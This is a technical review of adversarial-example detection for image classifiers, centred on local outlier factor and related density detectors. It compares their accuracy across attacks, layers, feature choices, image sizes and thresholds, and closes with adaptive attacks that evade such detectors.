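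Feature squeezing was the best detector in the table on two of the four minimal-attack rows and within 2 points of the best on the other two. It also scored 90.0% against DeepFool on an ordinary network, where Mahalanobis distance applied to the logits scored 80.1%, kernel density with uncertainty on hidden features 63.0%, LRD on hidden units 54.6% and whitening 50.6%. The two detectors that used the classifier's output were well ahead. Similarly, Walkowiak and colleagues found that softmax confidence beat LOF on DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and OnePixel. For these attacks, the useful signal seems to be how easily the label changes, and an image whose label changes easily need not lie in a sparse region of the hidden feature space.

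The experiment may understate what hidden features can do. When applied to hidden units in the same experiment, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) reached only 50.1% and 51.3% accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images, while Ma and colleagues reported an AUROC of 98.94% for LID against their version of that attack on CIFAR-10. The difference in metrics cannot explain such a large gap. Ma and colleagues combined all layers of the network and trained on adversarial examples, whereas every detector in the ResNet-50 experiment used the same selection of at most ten features. A different selection could also have changed how hidden units compared with image statistics.

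Two other attacks avoid fine noise and make changes that people tend to overlook. PerC-AL limits the change in perceived colour instead of pixel values, and the shadow attack adds smooth changes of brightness. On ResNet-50 with reverse training and CIFAR-10 images, whitening beat LRD on hidden units by 61.2% to 56.0% on PerC-AL and 71.6% to 59.6% on the shadow attack. On MNIST, hidden units did better than whitening on the shadow attack, by 88.7% to 45.3%. A smooth shadow adds little fine detail, so one would expect whitening to miss it.

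The detectors fail on different attacks, so combining them can help. A model that combined LRD on hidden units, whitening and feature squeezing scored between 67% and 93% on all seven CIFAR-10 cases in the table. Used separately, the three detectors had lowest scores of 51.6%, 53.3% and 57.0%. The combination did not beat the best single detector in every row, but a defender rarely knows which attack to expect and so can't choose the best detector in advance.

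### PGD and the amount of visible noise

The ResNet-50 experiment left out PGD, the attack that LOF had detected best in the tests by Walkowiak and colleagues. Liu and colleagues listed CIFAR-10 results for several detectors, which help to fill this gap. Two of the detectors use hidden features: LID, and a combination of kernel density with the uncertainty of the network's predictions. A third, NSS, uses natural scene statistics similar to those in BRISQUE. All three are trained on sample attacks. The table shows detection rates in per cent, with false positive rates in brackets. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which applies FGSM repeatedly.

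| Attack | Kernel density and uncertainty | LID | Image statistics (NSS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35.0 (7.3) | 53.0 (3.8) | 87.6 (6.6) |
| PGD | 92.3 (1.0) | 94.4 (1.8) | 57.1 (6.6) |
| Basic iterative method | 84.5 (2.2) | 88.1 (3.7) | 52.2 (6.6) |
| DeepFool | 54.0 (1.4) | 63.6 (6.1) | 50.2 (6.6) |

Hidden features were far better at detecting PGD and the closely related basic iterative method, with fewer false alarms, while image statistics were far better at detecting FGSM. In a separate measurement at a common budget of 0.1, the average $L_2$ size was 5.4 for FGSM, 3.8 for PGD and 3.2 for the basic iterative method. The detection rates of the image statistics fall in the same order. One would expect this if image statistics respond to the amount of noise in the image and hidden features respond to how far the attack pushes the image into a wrong class. At a budget of 16/255, image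 statistics detected 93.2% of PGD images, so the advantage of hidden features shrank when the noise was stronger.

Detectors using image statistics caught half of the DeepFool attacks here but almost none in the ResNet-50 experiment. The two experiments used different detectors, networks and training examples, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The evidence that image statistics contain nothing useful about minimal attacks is therefore weaker than the run of 50% scores suggests.

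Other pixel-based detectors also depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. Liu and colleagues cite MagNet, an autoencoder-based detector, which caught 100% of FGSM images at a budget of 32 brightness steps but only 3% at 16.

Liu and colleagues responded by building a detector that computes two scores for each image. The first is the squared error between the image and a small autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the second is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the image and the reconstruction. An isolation forest, which identifies points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, then flags images with an unusual pair of scores.

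The two scores detected different attacks. PGD images at a budget of 0.1 had reconstruction errors outside the normal range, but their predictions changed no more than those of clean images. Carlini-Wagner images had normal reconstruction errors, but most had unusually large changes in prediction. The detector caught every FGSM and PGD image on CIFAR-10 and 83% of DeepFool images, with a false positive rate of about 10%. The test used only 100 clean images, but it suggests that a defender can detect both kinds of attack without using hidden-layer density, as long as the detector can run the classifier on a second version of the image.

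### LOF on statistics of weather data

A test with weather data shows how LOF itself behaves on input statistics. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) attacked neural networks that forecast the weather. Their attack slightly changes past temperature readings to move the forecast for a chosen place towards a chosen value. It changes rapid local variations more than broad patterns, so that the readings keep their natural structure.

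To test whether standard detectors would detect adversarial inputs, Deng and colleagues used a wavelet transform to split inputs into components at several scales, then ran LOF on statistics of those components rather than on the forecasting network's hidden features.

| Attack | Detection rate (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100 | 77 |
| FGSM | 94 | 76 |
| PGD, adapted to forecasts | 60 | 67 |
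| FABLE | 53 | 64 |

LOF again caught crude perturbations and missed many carefully optimised ones. The detection rates overstate its performance, because the precision figures imply about 0.3 false alarms for every adversarial input. If half the inputs were clean, the false positive rate was about 30%, and the balanced accuracy was 82% for FGSM and 62% for FABLE.

Deng and colleagues concluded that such attacks call for more sophisticated methods, such as isolation forest, which caught 95% of the FABLE inputs but also raised about 0.5 false alarms per adversarial input. Assuming again that there were equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, its balanced accuracy was about 72%, which is better than LOF's.

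### Earlier tests of density and distribution in pixels

Two studies from 2017 had already argued that adversarial images are statistically unusual in the input space. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a neural network that estimates the probability of an image one value at a time:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

They trained it on clean images only and then ranked each new image against the training images. If $T$ of the $N$ training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is

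$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

An image that is more probable than only 499 of 50,000 training images gets a p-value of 1%. A low p-value suggests that the image comes from a different distribution than the training set.

This method can detect changes that hardly affect distances between images, because small changes in the probability of each pixel value multiply. If a perturbation makes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image just 1% less probable, the probability of the whole image falls by a factor of about $1.01^{3072}$, or 19 trillion. The attacks in the study had a budget of 8/255. The test worked especially well on FGSM and the basic iterative method, and the p-values of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images also differed clearly from those of clean images. A good model of the pixels can therefore detect small perturbations, even though pixel distances are a poor basis for LOF.

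The test also flagged random noise of the same size. This noise lowered an ordinary ResNet's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, whereas FGSM lowered it to 15%. Such a detector responds to any departure from clean training images, harmful or not, so a slightly noisy camera could cause many false alarms. Hidden features may have an advantage here because a classifier is already insensitive to much of the random noise in an image.

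Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested batches of inputs instead of single ones. They measured the maximum mean discrepancy between two batches, $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(A, B) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big( \bar{g}(A) - \bar{g}(B) \big),$$

where $\bar{g}(A)$ is the average of the function $g$ over the inputs in $A$. The test searches a family of functions $\mathcal{G}$ for the one whose average differs most between the two batches. It then resamples the data many times to find out how large a difference would arise by chance.

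Grosse and colleagues applied the test to raw inputs from MNIST, an Android app dataset and a medical dataset. Batches of 50 adversarial inputs were often enough to reveal a difference from the training data. They argued that some difference must exist, because a classifier that does well on its training distribution would otherwise label adversarial inputs correctly.

Attacked images can differ from normal images as a group without each one being an outlier. If an attack raises some statistic by half a standard deviation, a test on a single image with a false positive rate of 5% detects only about 13% of attacks. The average of 50 attacked images is $0.5 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 3.5$ standard errors above the normal mean, and a test on that average detects about 97% of attacked batches. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that their test could not identify individual adversarial inputs. To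 do that, they trained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. They also noted that later work had defeated their approach with optimisation-based attacks.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) later compared the features of natural and adversarial images at several layers of a ResNet-18. It found the largest discrepancy in the second-to-last fully connected layer and therefore moved the batch test to hidden features. Researchers still use the resulting method, SAMMD, as a baseline, for instance in *USAD* (2026). The discrepancy supports the idea that attacks shift the distribution of hidden features, but LOF scores one image at a time and so needs a much larger shift than a batch test does.

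### Replacing the raw features

In some systems, the attacker leaves the image unchanged, so only a detector that examines the features can help. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies a system in which a camera or other small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. The attacker intercepts the features and replaces them.

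The attack uses a variational autoencoder, a type that can also generate realistic new data from its compressed codes. The attacker trains it on intercepted features, then mixes the code $z_o$ of the genuine features with a target code $z_t$:

$$z_\nu = (1 - \nu) z_o + \nu z_t.$$

A larger $\nu$ makes the attack stronger. The attacker turns the mixed code back into features and sends them to the server. Because the autoencoder has learned to imitate genuine features, Yousefi and Debroy expected the false features to overlap strongly with the genuine ones and make detectors that work directly on raw features unreliable.

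Their detector uses a second autoencoder, trained on genuine features, and computes two scores: the reconstruction error and the latent shift, which is the code's distance from where the codes of genuine features normally lie. A simple distance threshold on the two scores caught 94.5% of attacks on VGG19 features, with a false positive rate of 0.4%.

Noise on the connection affected the detector far more than the classifier. Even severe noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but in a noisy test the detector's false positive rate rose to 30.1%. Yousefi and Debroy then added the median of the reconstruction errors across features and their typical deviation from that median, two measures that a few large errors cannot distort. Under moderate noise, this raised the AUROC at one layer of VGG19 from 35–73%, depending on the strength of the attack, to 82–86%.

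The baseline in this last comparison used the same two scores without the noise measures, so the comparison does not measure how much the scores improve on raw features. LOF was not among the detectors, and the final version used a one-class support vector machine. The attack and the detector both rely on variational autoencoders, so this design may be less successful against pixel perturbations.

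## How layer, feature choice, image size and threshold change the result

Anyone setting up a LOF detector must choose which activations to store, how many neighbours to compare and where to set the threshold. The classifier's training and image size also affect the result. Some of these choices can change detection from near-perfect to no better than chance, while others have little effect.

### Pooling and layers

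Global average pooling keeps only the average of each channel's grid of values. Suppose a channel with four positions has the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 for a clean image and 4, 0, 0 and 0 for an attacked one. Both average 1, so average pooling hides the change, even though the largest value has risen from 1 to 4. Many classifiers compute their class scores from these averages, so an attack that changes the predicted label has to control them but may leave other statistics looking odd.

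Walkowiak and colleagues tried four other ways to summarise the grid:

- Global maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each channel.
- CroW weights the channels and positions before adding up the values.
- SCDA keeps only the largest connected region where the total activation is above average.
- Layer-concatenated pooling averages the channels of several layers and joins the results.

For ordinary outliers, they compared two of these with average pooling, using only LOF. The table shows the AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10 networks detecting house numbers from SVHN.

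| Network | Average pooling | CroW | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 95.8 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| WideResNet | 95.3 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 76.1 | 76.6 | 92.7 |

Using several layers helped most where LOF had performed worst. On CIFAR-100, whose images are much more like CIFAR-10's, using several layers added less than 2 points for any of the three networks.

For adversarial images, Walkowiak and colleagues reported the other pooling methods only as part of their ensemble. The ensemble computes LOF, Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence for each of the five kinds of features, which gives 15 scores. It rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and combines them with a small neural network.

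| Attack | Ensemble AUROC, average pooling only | Ensemble AUROC, all five methods |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.3 | 93.0 |
| OnePixel | 75.4 | 82.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.9 | 88.0 |
| DeepFool | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| Square | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| PGD | 99.3 | 99.7 |

With average-pooled features (first column), the ensemble did no better than softmax confidence alone on DeepFool and OnePixel. The detector's pooling method should not affect the classifier's confidence, so the later gains probably came from LOF or Mahalanobis distance on the new features.

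However, the small network needed labelled outliers to learn how to combine the scores, whereas LOF alone needs no examples of attacks. Walkowiak and colleagues trained the network on a random 20% of the images, including about 200 adversarial ones, apparently from the same attack they then tested. They warn that such methods get worse when the outliers differ in kind from those used for tuning, so a user who doesn't know which attack to expect may not get the figures in the second column.

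They also tested the ensemble without LOF, though only on ordinary outliers. This lowered its score by at most 0.7 points in 10 of 12 tests. In the other two, both with SVHN images, the score fell by 3.6 points on MobileNetV2 and 6.9 on VGG16.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) varied the choice of layers more systematically. Their detector records the range of each feature over groups of similar training images, then counts how many of a new image's features fall outside those ranges. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, the last hidden layer alone gave an AUROC of 83.5% for images from very different datasets and 79.6% for images from similar ones. Adding three convolutional layers raised the first figure to 90.0% but lowered the second to 77.1%. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that similar datasets share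 the edges and textures that early layers respond to, so those layers mostly add noise.

The same reasoning may apply to attacks, although these images were not adversarial. FGSM disturbs the texture of the whole image, and the AUROC for detecting it also rose the most when Walkowiak and colleagues added features. A DeepFool perturbation is so faint that it may change early-layer features very little, but the shift it causes usually grows with depth. A LOF user can reasonably start with the last hidden layer and add earlier ones if large, noisy perturbations are the main concern.

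### The number of neighbours

The ResNet-50 experiment that compared hidden units with image statistics also tested different values of k, the number of neighbours. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, both LOF and LRD worked best with k at about eight. LRD detected attacks clearly more accurately than LOF. Changing k affected LOF more, but neither score's accuracy varied by more than about 6 points. LOF may be more sensitive because it also uses the neighbours' densities, which change with k too.

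The earlier example, with four clean points in a dense cluster and four in a sparse one, shows what goes wrong when k is too large. An image at 6, just outside the dense cluster, gets these scores:

| k | LOF |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 1.00 |

When k is 4, the fourth-nearest neighbour of every point in the dense cluster is in the other cluster, about 100 away. This sets a floor of about 100 on reachability distances to points in the dense cluster, so all distances near it are treated as equally long and the local outlier factor no longer distinguishes the outlier.

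The number of neighbours, k, should stay well below the number of reference images in the smallest natural group. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, far more than k = 8 or k = 20. The limit matters more if a user shrinks the reference set or compares each image with a single small class.

### Too many features

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give an example with 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1. In 2,048 dimensions, a smaller cube that holds ten of the points on average needs sides of

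$$\left(\frac{10}{50{,}000}\right)^{1/2048} \approx 0.996,$$

which is almost the whole space. In two dimensions, sides of 0.014 would be enough. A point's "nearest" neighbours in the large space are hardly nearer than anything else.

A squared distance adds up one contribution per feature. If the contributions are independent, high and low ones tend to cancel out, so the total varies less relative to its average as the number of features grows. The distance between two random points in a cube typically varies by about 19% in 10 dimensions and 1.3% in 2,048. LOF is a ratio of average distances, so with many features it gets close to 1 for nearly every point. Real hidden features are far from independent, which makes the problem milder than this calculation implies.

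Irrelevant features can also make an attack harder to detect. Suppose that clean features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack shifts ten of them by 3 each. If the detector uses only those ten, the squared distance to a typical clean image rises from about 20 to 110, so the distance more than doubles. If it uses all 2,048, the squared distance rises from 4,096 to 4,186, and the distance grows by only 1%.

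The ResNet-50 experiment dealt with this by first keeping only the ten hidden units that FGSM changed most. LRD then drew its random subsets from those ten, which stops any single feature from dominating every distance. The order matters because, in the example above, a random ten of the 2,048 features would usually include none of the ten that the attack shifts.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that selecting features at random works much less well than choosing relevant ones. They trained a CIFAR-100 network so that each class score could depend only on the quarter of the features that contributed most to it. They then measured nearest-neighbour distance, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images.

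| Training | Share of outliers accepted (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 47.2 | 85.3 |
| Random quarter of the features | 42.2 | 85.0 |
| Least relevant quarter | 64.0 | 80.8 |
| Most relevant quarter | 31.3 | 90.8 |

Keeping only 5% of the features made detection worse again. Ghosal and colleagues explain the trade-off with a limit on how well a detector can estimate the difference in density between normal and unusual regions:

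$$\hat{\Delta}(m) \ge \Delta(m) - O\!\left(\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, $N$ is the number of reference images and $\Delta(m)$ is the true difference in density. The first error term grows with $m$, so extra features help only if they increase $\Delta(m)$ by more than they increase this error. The second term shrinks as $k$ grows, because an average over more neighbours is less noisy.

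The outliers in this test were again ordinary images, and the method requires retraining the classifier. The ResNet-50 experiment avoided retraining by selecting features after training, but this approach needs sample attacks, and features that react strongly to FGSM may be the wrong ones for detecting DeepFool.

### Image size

In the ResNet-50 experiment, detection was best on the smallest images and worst on the largest. The table shows the percentage accuracy of LRD on hidden units, where guessing scores 50%. An STL-10 image has 27,648 values, nine times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

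| Attack | Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Ordinary | 82.9 | 68.0 | 51.1 |
| FGSM | Adversarial | 92.8 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| FGSM | Reverse cross-entropy | 95.5 | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| DeepFool | Ordinary | 72.6 | 54.6 | 50.7 |
| DeepFool | Adversarial | 74.4 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| DeepFool | Reverse cross-entropy | 92.5 | 77.5 | 64.7 |

On STL-10, LRD did clearly better than guessing only with reverse training, where it scored 64.7% on DeepFool and 62.4% on the shadow attack.

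The columns differ in how much FGSM changed each value, as well as in image size. FGSM spread the same $L_2$ budget over more values in larger images, so the shift per value fell from about 46/255 on MNIST to 8/255 on STL-10. This fainter noise does not explain the DeepFool results, because DeepFool usually needs far less than the budget.

The STL-10 classifiers were also weaker. The ordinary one labelled 71.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.2% on CIFAR-10. Images that the network already mislabelled counted as attacked, so even a perfect detector could have scored only about 86% on DeepFool with the ordinary STL-10 network. Most of LRD's results were too far below this limit for it to explain them.

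Tests on Tiny ImageNet suggest that image size alone does not determine the result. Its images have 12,288 values, four times as many as those of CIFAR-10. A detector that combined LRD with whitening and feature squeezing reached 95.4% on FGSM with an ordinary Tiny ImageNet network, but only 52.0% on STL-10. Against Carlini-Wagner it was close to chance on both datasets, at 55.3% and 53.1%. LRD was not tested separately on Tiny ImageNet, so whitening may have produced much of the success on FGSM.

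Nearest-neighbour detectors don't always get worse on larger images either. Yun and colleagues list AUROCs for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, an older method that compares an image with training examples at several layers. Against PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.02, it reached 51.2% on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on ImageNet. Another nearest-neighbour method was close to chance on both, at 54.5% and 51.1%. The networks differed, and a fixed $L_\infty$ budget allows a larger total perturbation on a larger image, whereas the ResNet-50 experiment held the total fixed. To find out whether LOF will work on large photographs, users have to test it on those photographs with the relevant attacks and budgets.

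### How the classifier was trained

No training method in the table was best in every case. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised LRD's accuracy on FGSM by 17 points but did not improve it on DeepFool. Reverse cross-entropy training raised accuracy on DeepFool by 23 points and slightly lowered it on FGSM.

These effects did not carry over to VGG-13, another network trained on CIFAR-10. LRD's accuracy on FGSM fell from 69.0% to 48.9% with adversarial training and to 57.0% with reverse training. Reverse training raised its accuracy on DeepFool only from 51.9% to 54.6%.

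Reverse training can also make the classifier much less accurate on clean images. Clean accuracy hardly changed on MNIST, but it fell from 71.1% to 61.4% on STL-10 and from 58.1% to 3.0% on Tiny ImageNet. With adversarial training, clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 55.9%. Reverse training probably did so badly there because it penalises the network for its probabilities on almost every class, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, while MNIST and STL-10 have ten each.

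The combined detector got its best FGSM result on Tiny ImageNet, 97.6%, with this useless network. Reports should therefore always give the classifier's clean accuracy beside the detection score. Retraining a classifier to improve LOF detection is hard to justify unless tests on that network show a gain.

### Setting the threshold on clean images

A threshold needs clean images that nobody has used to train the classifier or build the detector. Yun and colleagues give a precise rule. Score $n$ such images, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use as the threshold the score with rank

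$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate the user wants. With 99 images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. If a new clean image comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the last five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

Under this rule, a target rate of 5% requires at least 19 clean images, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer images, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the detector can't flag anything without breaking its guarantee.

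The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of calibration images, so the rate from any one set can differ from the target. With 100 images and a 5% target, the true rate is typically off by about 2 percentage points. Yun and colleagues calibrated their own detector on 5,000 images and measured a rate of 5.58% on another 5,000.

Setting the threshold on the same images used to build the detector can cause much larger errors. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a Mahalanobis detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class. With the threshold set on its training images, the detector caught every altered image, even those designed to evade it, but it also flagged 77% of new clean images. When Borji set the threshold on separate images, the apparent robustness disappeared.

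Such an error can arise even if the training images are perfectly typical. Suppose a class has 5,000 images with 512 normally distributed features. A covariance matrix estimated from those images fits them slightly too well, so their squared distances average about 512, while those of new images average about 571. A threshold that flags the top 5% of training scores would be about 562, and it would flag nearly 60% of new clean images.

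LOF does not estimate a covariance matrix, but a threshold set on the training images will still be too low if the network maps those images closer together than new ones.

### False alarms from blur, noise and new cameras

A threshold that works on clean test images can fail when the images change in harmless ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) points out that a blurry picture of a dog should still count as a dog, but *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that every outlier detector it tested reacted to common corruptions of ImageNet photographs.

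In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) trained a network on MNIST digits and tested whether Mahalanobis distance could tell digits from photographs and textures. The average AUROC was above 99% when only MNIST digits counted as normal, but fell to 67.5% when digits from two other collections were also included.

One medical test used a network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, then added X-rays from other hospitals and machines. The outliers were bone X-rays and CT scans, which should have been easy to tell apart from chest X-rays. With a threshold that rejected 5% of the valid chest X-rays, Mahalanobis distance rejected only 0.3% of the outliers.

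Yang and colleagues traced part of the problem to image style, such as contrast and lighting. The average and spread of each channel in the first layer alone separated MNIST from the other datasets almost perfectly. Adding early layers to a LOF detector could therefore make it more sensitive to a new camera as well as to FGSM noise. To correct for style, they estimated how unusual an image was in late layers and subtracted how unusual it was in the first. This raised the AUROC on the medical test's bone X-rays and CT scans from 80.0% to 97.2%. However, the subtraction might also cancel traces of an attack in early layers.

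These tests did not include LOF, but the worked example shows how its scores could change. If a new camera moves every image's features by 3, a clean image at 3 moves to 6 and scores 2.33, while one at 130 moves to 133 and scores 1.10. False alarms would then be concentrated in the classes with the most tightly clustered features.

Some detectors seem to tolerate at least one harmless change. The detector proposed by Kaul and colleagues was still 96.4% accurate on images with ordinary Gaussian noise. They took the noise from a benchmark that also includes blur, snow and fog, but gave figures only for the noise.

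Yun and colleagues found that severe but harmless changes to images could push their detector's false positive rate well above its target. Resetting the threshold using clean images from the new conditions brought the rate back to 4.5–5.4% for all five changes they tested.

However, a new threshold can reduce the number of attacks detected. Suppose that clean scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and that attacked images score 2 higher on average. A threshold with a 5% false positive rate then detects 64% of attacks. If blur raises the clean scores by 1 and leaves the attacked scores unchanged, the false positive rate rises to 26%. Raising the threshold restores the 5% rate, but the detector then catches only 26% of attacks.

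With LOF, the user can instead add clean images from the new camera to the reference set and recompute the densities. Similar images then have close neighbours again, and their scores should fall back towards 1. The user still has to set the threshold again, using other images from the same camera.

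## Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector changes an image's hidden features only as a side effect of changing its label, but one who knows that the detector measures those features can also change them deliberately. LOF calculates its score from the features, the classifier calculates the features from the pixels, and the attacker controls the pixels. The attacker can therefore work out how each pixel affects the score, as they do for the label, and search for an image that gets both a wrong label and a low score.

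An image can fool the classifier and evade a detector that uses the last hidden layer if its features in that layer lie among those of clean images from a wrong class. Sabour and colleagues made such images by feature matching.

Evading the detector can still require a larger change to the features than fooling the classifier alone. In the earlier example, clean images lie at 0 to 3 and at 100 to 130. If the classifier's boundary is midway between the two clusters, at 51.5, an attacker who starts at 3 has to move the features by 48.5 to change the label. With an LOF threshold of 1.5, the attacker has to continue to 85 before the score falls to the threshold, which makes the total move 82, about 70% further.

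Whether moving the features farther requires a larger change to the pixels depends on the network. The argument for hidden features assumes that the network amplifies small perturbations, which also helps an attacker who knows about the detector. If a small perturbation can move an image's features far from those of all clean images, a perturbation of the same size in a different direction may be able to move them close to those of clean images from another class.

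Most of the evidence comes from attacks on relatives of LOF, such as kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and local reachability density (LRD).

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and evaded all of them. Even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, six were much less effective than their inventors believed, because the inventors had mostly tested them on attacks weaker than Carlini and Wagner's. Against an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted to it, five made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped noticeably only on simple images.

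The adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded, so the useful measure is how much larger the perturbation had to be. The table gives its average $L_2$ size for three of the detectors.

| Detector | What it examines | Images | Without the detector | Evading the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | The image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Kernel density | Last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
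| Small neural network | An early hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

Feinman and colleagues' kernel density method is the closest of the ten detectors to LOF. To evade it on MNIST, attackers had to change images 86% more, enough for people to begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it did well there because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

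On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher kernel density score than the original in 80% of cases, so a detector that flags low density would usually have rated the attacked version as less suspicious. The attack was minimal and oblivious, meaning it did not try to evade the detector. The result is therefore also evidence against the idea that such attacks leave features in the gap between classes.

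Keeping the reference set secret did not help either. In one test on MNIST, the defender's detector used 95% of the training images and the attacker had only the other 5%. The attacker built a density estimate from that 5%, and images made using it evaded the defender's detector with no increase in distortion. LOF also depends on where clean images lie in general, so a secret reference set would probably protect it no better.

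Detectors that used only the input did not do better. The whitening detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel worked on MNIST because the border pixels of a digit are almost always zero, and an ordinary attack changes them slightly. An attacker can evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. The batch test of Grosse and colleagues also failed to detect the Carlini-Wagner attack, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in a batch.

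The most resistant detector on CIFAR-10 was a second method from Feinman and colleagues. It runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and flags images whose predictions vary. Evading it took about five times as much distortion, although people still could not see the changes. The first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. A better-designed attack then succeeded 98% of the time, so a detector's resistance to one adaptive attack may only mean that the attack was poorly designed.

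### Evasion at almost no cost

A more recent experiment by Borji measured how hard it is to evade a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance on hidden features. The images were altered so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, but the classifier still gave them their original, correct labels. In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and about 8% of the most heavily altered ones. The classifier stayed correct and almost completely confident.

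Softmax confidence flagged none of these images. Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-18 flagged all of them, with the threshold set for 5% false positives on separate clean images. Borji then added this distance to the attack's objective as a penalty. The table shows how the results changed with the penalty's weight, relative to the smallest weight tested.

| Relative weight of the penalty | Images that keep their label (%) | Detected by the attacked detector (%) | Detected by a separate detector (%) |
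|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest penalty reduced detection from 100% to 0%. The attack still succeeded on every image, and the size of the change rose only from 12.02 to 12.05. The last column is for a detector that Borji fitted on different clean images and did not use in the attack. It failed in the same way, so the attacker needed to know the kind of detector but not its exact parameters.

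Changing the detector's design gave little protection. The attack on a detector with one covariance matrix for all classes also evaded a detector with a separate matrix for each class. A detector on an earlier layer still caught 22% of the images, until the attack included that layer too. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, the smallest penalty was again enough to evade detection. With a vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance caught only 43% of the images without the penalty and none with it.

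A nearest-neighbour detector never flagged these images, even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. The detector compared the angles between feature vectors, and the vectors of the altered images pointed in nearly the same direction as those of clean images. A version of LOF that uses angles, such as LOF_D, would probably miss them too, but the result doesn't show whether LOF with Euclidean distance would detect them.

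These findings apply to ordinary adversarial images only by analogy, because the attacker's task here was easier in two ways. The image had to keep its label, so the attacker could satisfy both the classifier and the detector by keeping the features near their original class, whereas an ordinary attacker has to move them to a different class. The attacker could also change the pixels much more. An $L_2$ size of 12 is about seven times the maximum that an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows, and more than the typical distance of 9.9 between a CIFAR-10 image and its nearest neighbour. The experiment shows that an attacker can very easily lower a feature-distance score when large pixel changes are allowed, but it does not show that this is possible within a small budget.

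### Density on hidden units under an adaptive attack

The ResNet-50 experiment that compared hidden units with image statistics also included an adaptive attack that aimed for ordinary wrong labels. The attack combined the Carlini-Wagner objective with each detector's score, within an $L_2$ budget of 5. The table gives each detector's accuracy in per cent when trained with the method that had worked best for it against DeepFool.

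| Detector | What it examines | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRD | Hidden units | 94.0 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | Hidden units | 91.2 | 48.9 | 49.8 |
| LID | Hidden units | 45.7 | 45.3 | 45.0 |
| LRD | Image statistics | 98.3 | 66.0 | 80.6 |
| Trained classifier | Image statistics | 99.0 | 61.9 | 49.8 |
| Whitening | Image | 59.9 | 79.2 | 45.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Logits | 98.8 | 47.4 | 47.9 |

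Detectors in this experiment had to pass at least 90% of clean images. A detector that passes exactly 90% and catches no attacks scores 45%, and LID scored almost exactly that on every dataset. LRD on hidden units scored 51.6% on CIFAR-10, so it caught at most 13% of the attacks, hardly more than the 10% that random flagging would catch.

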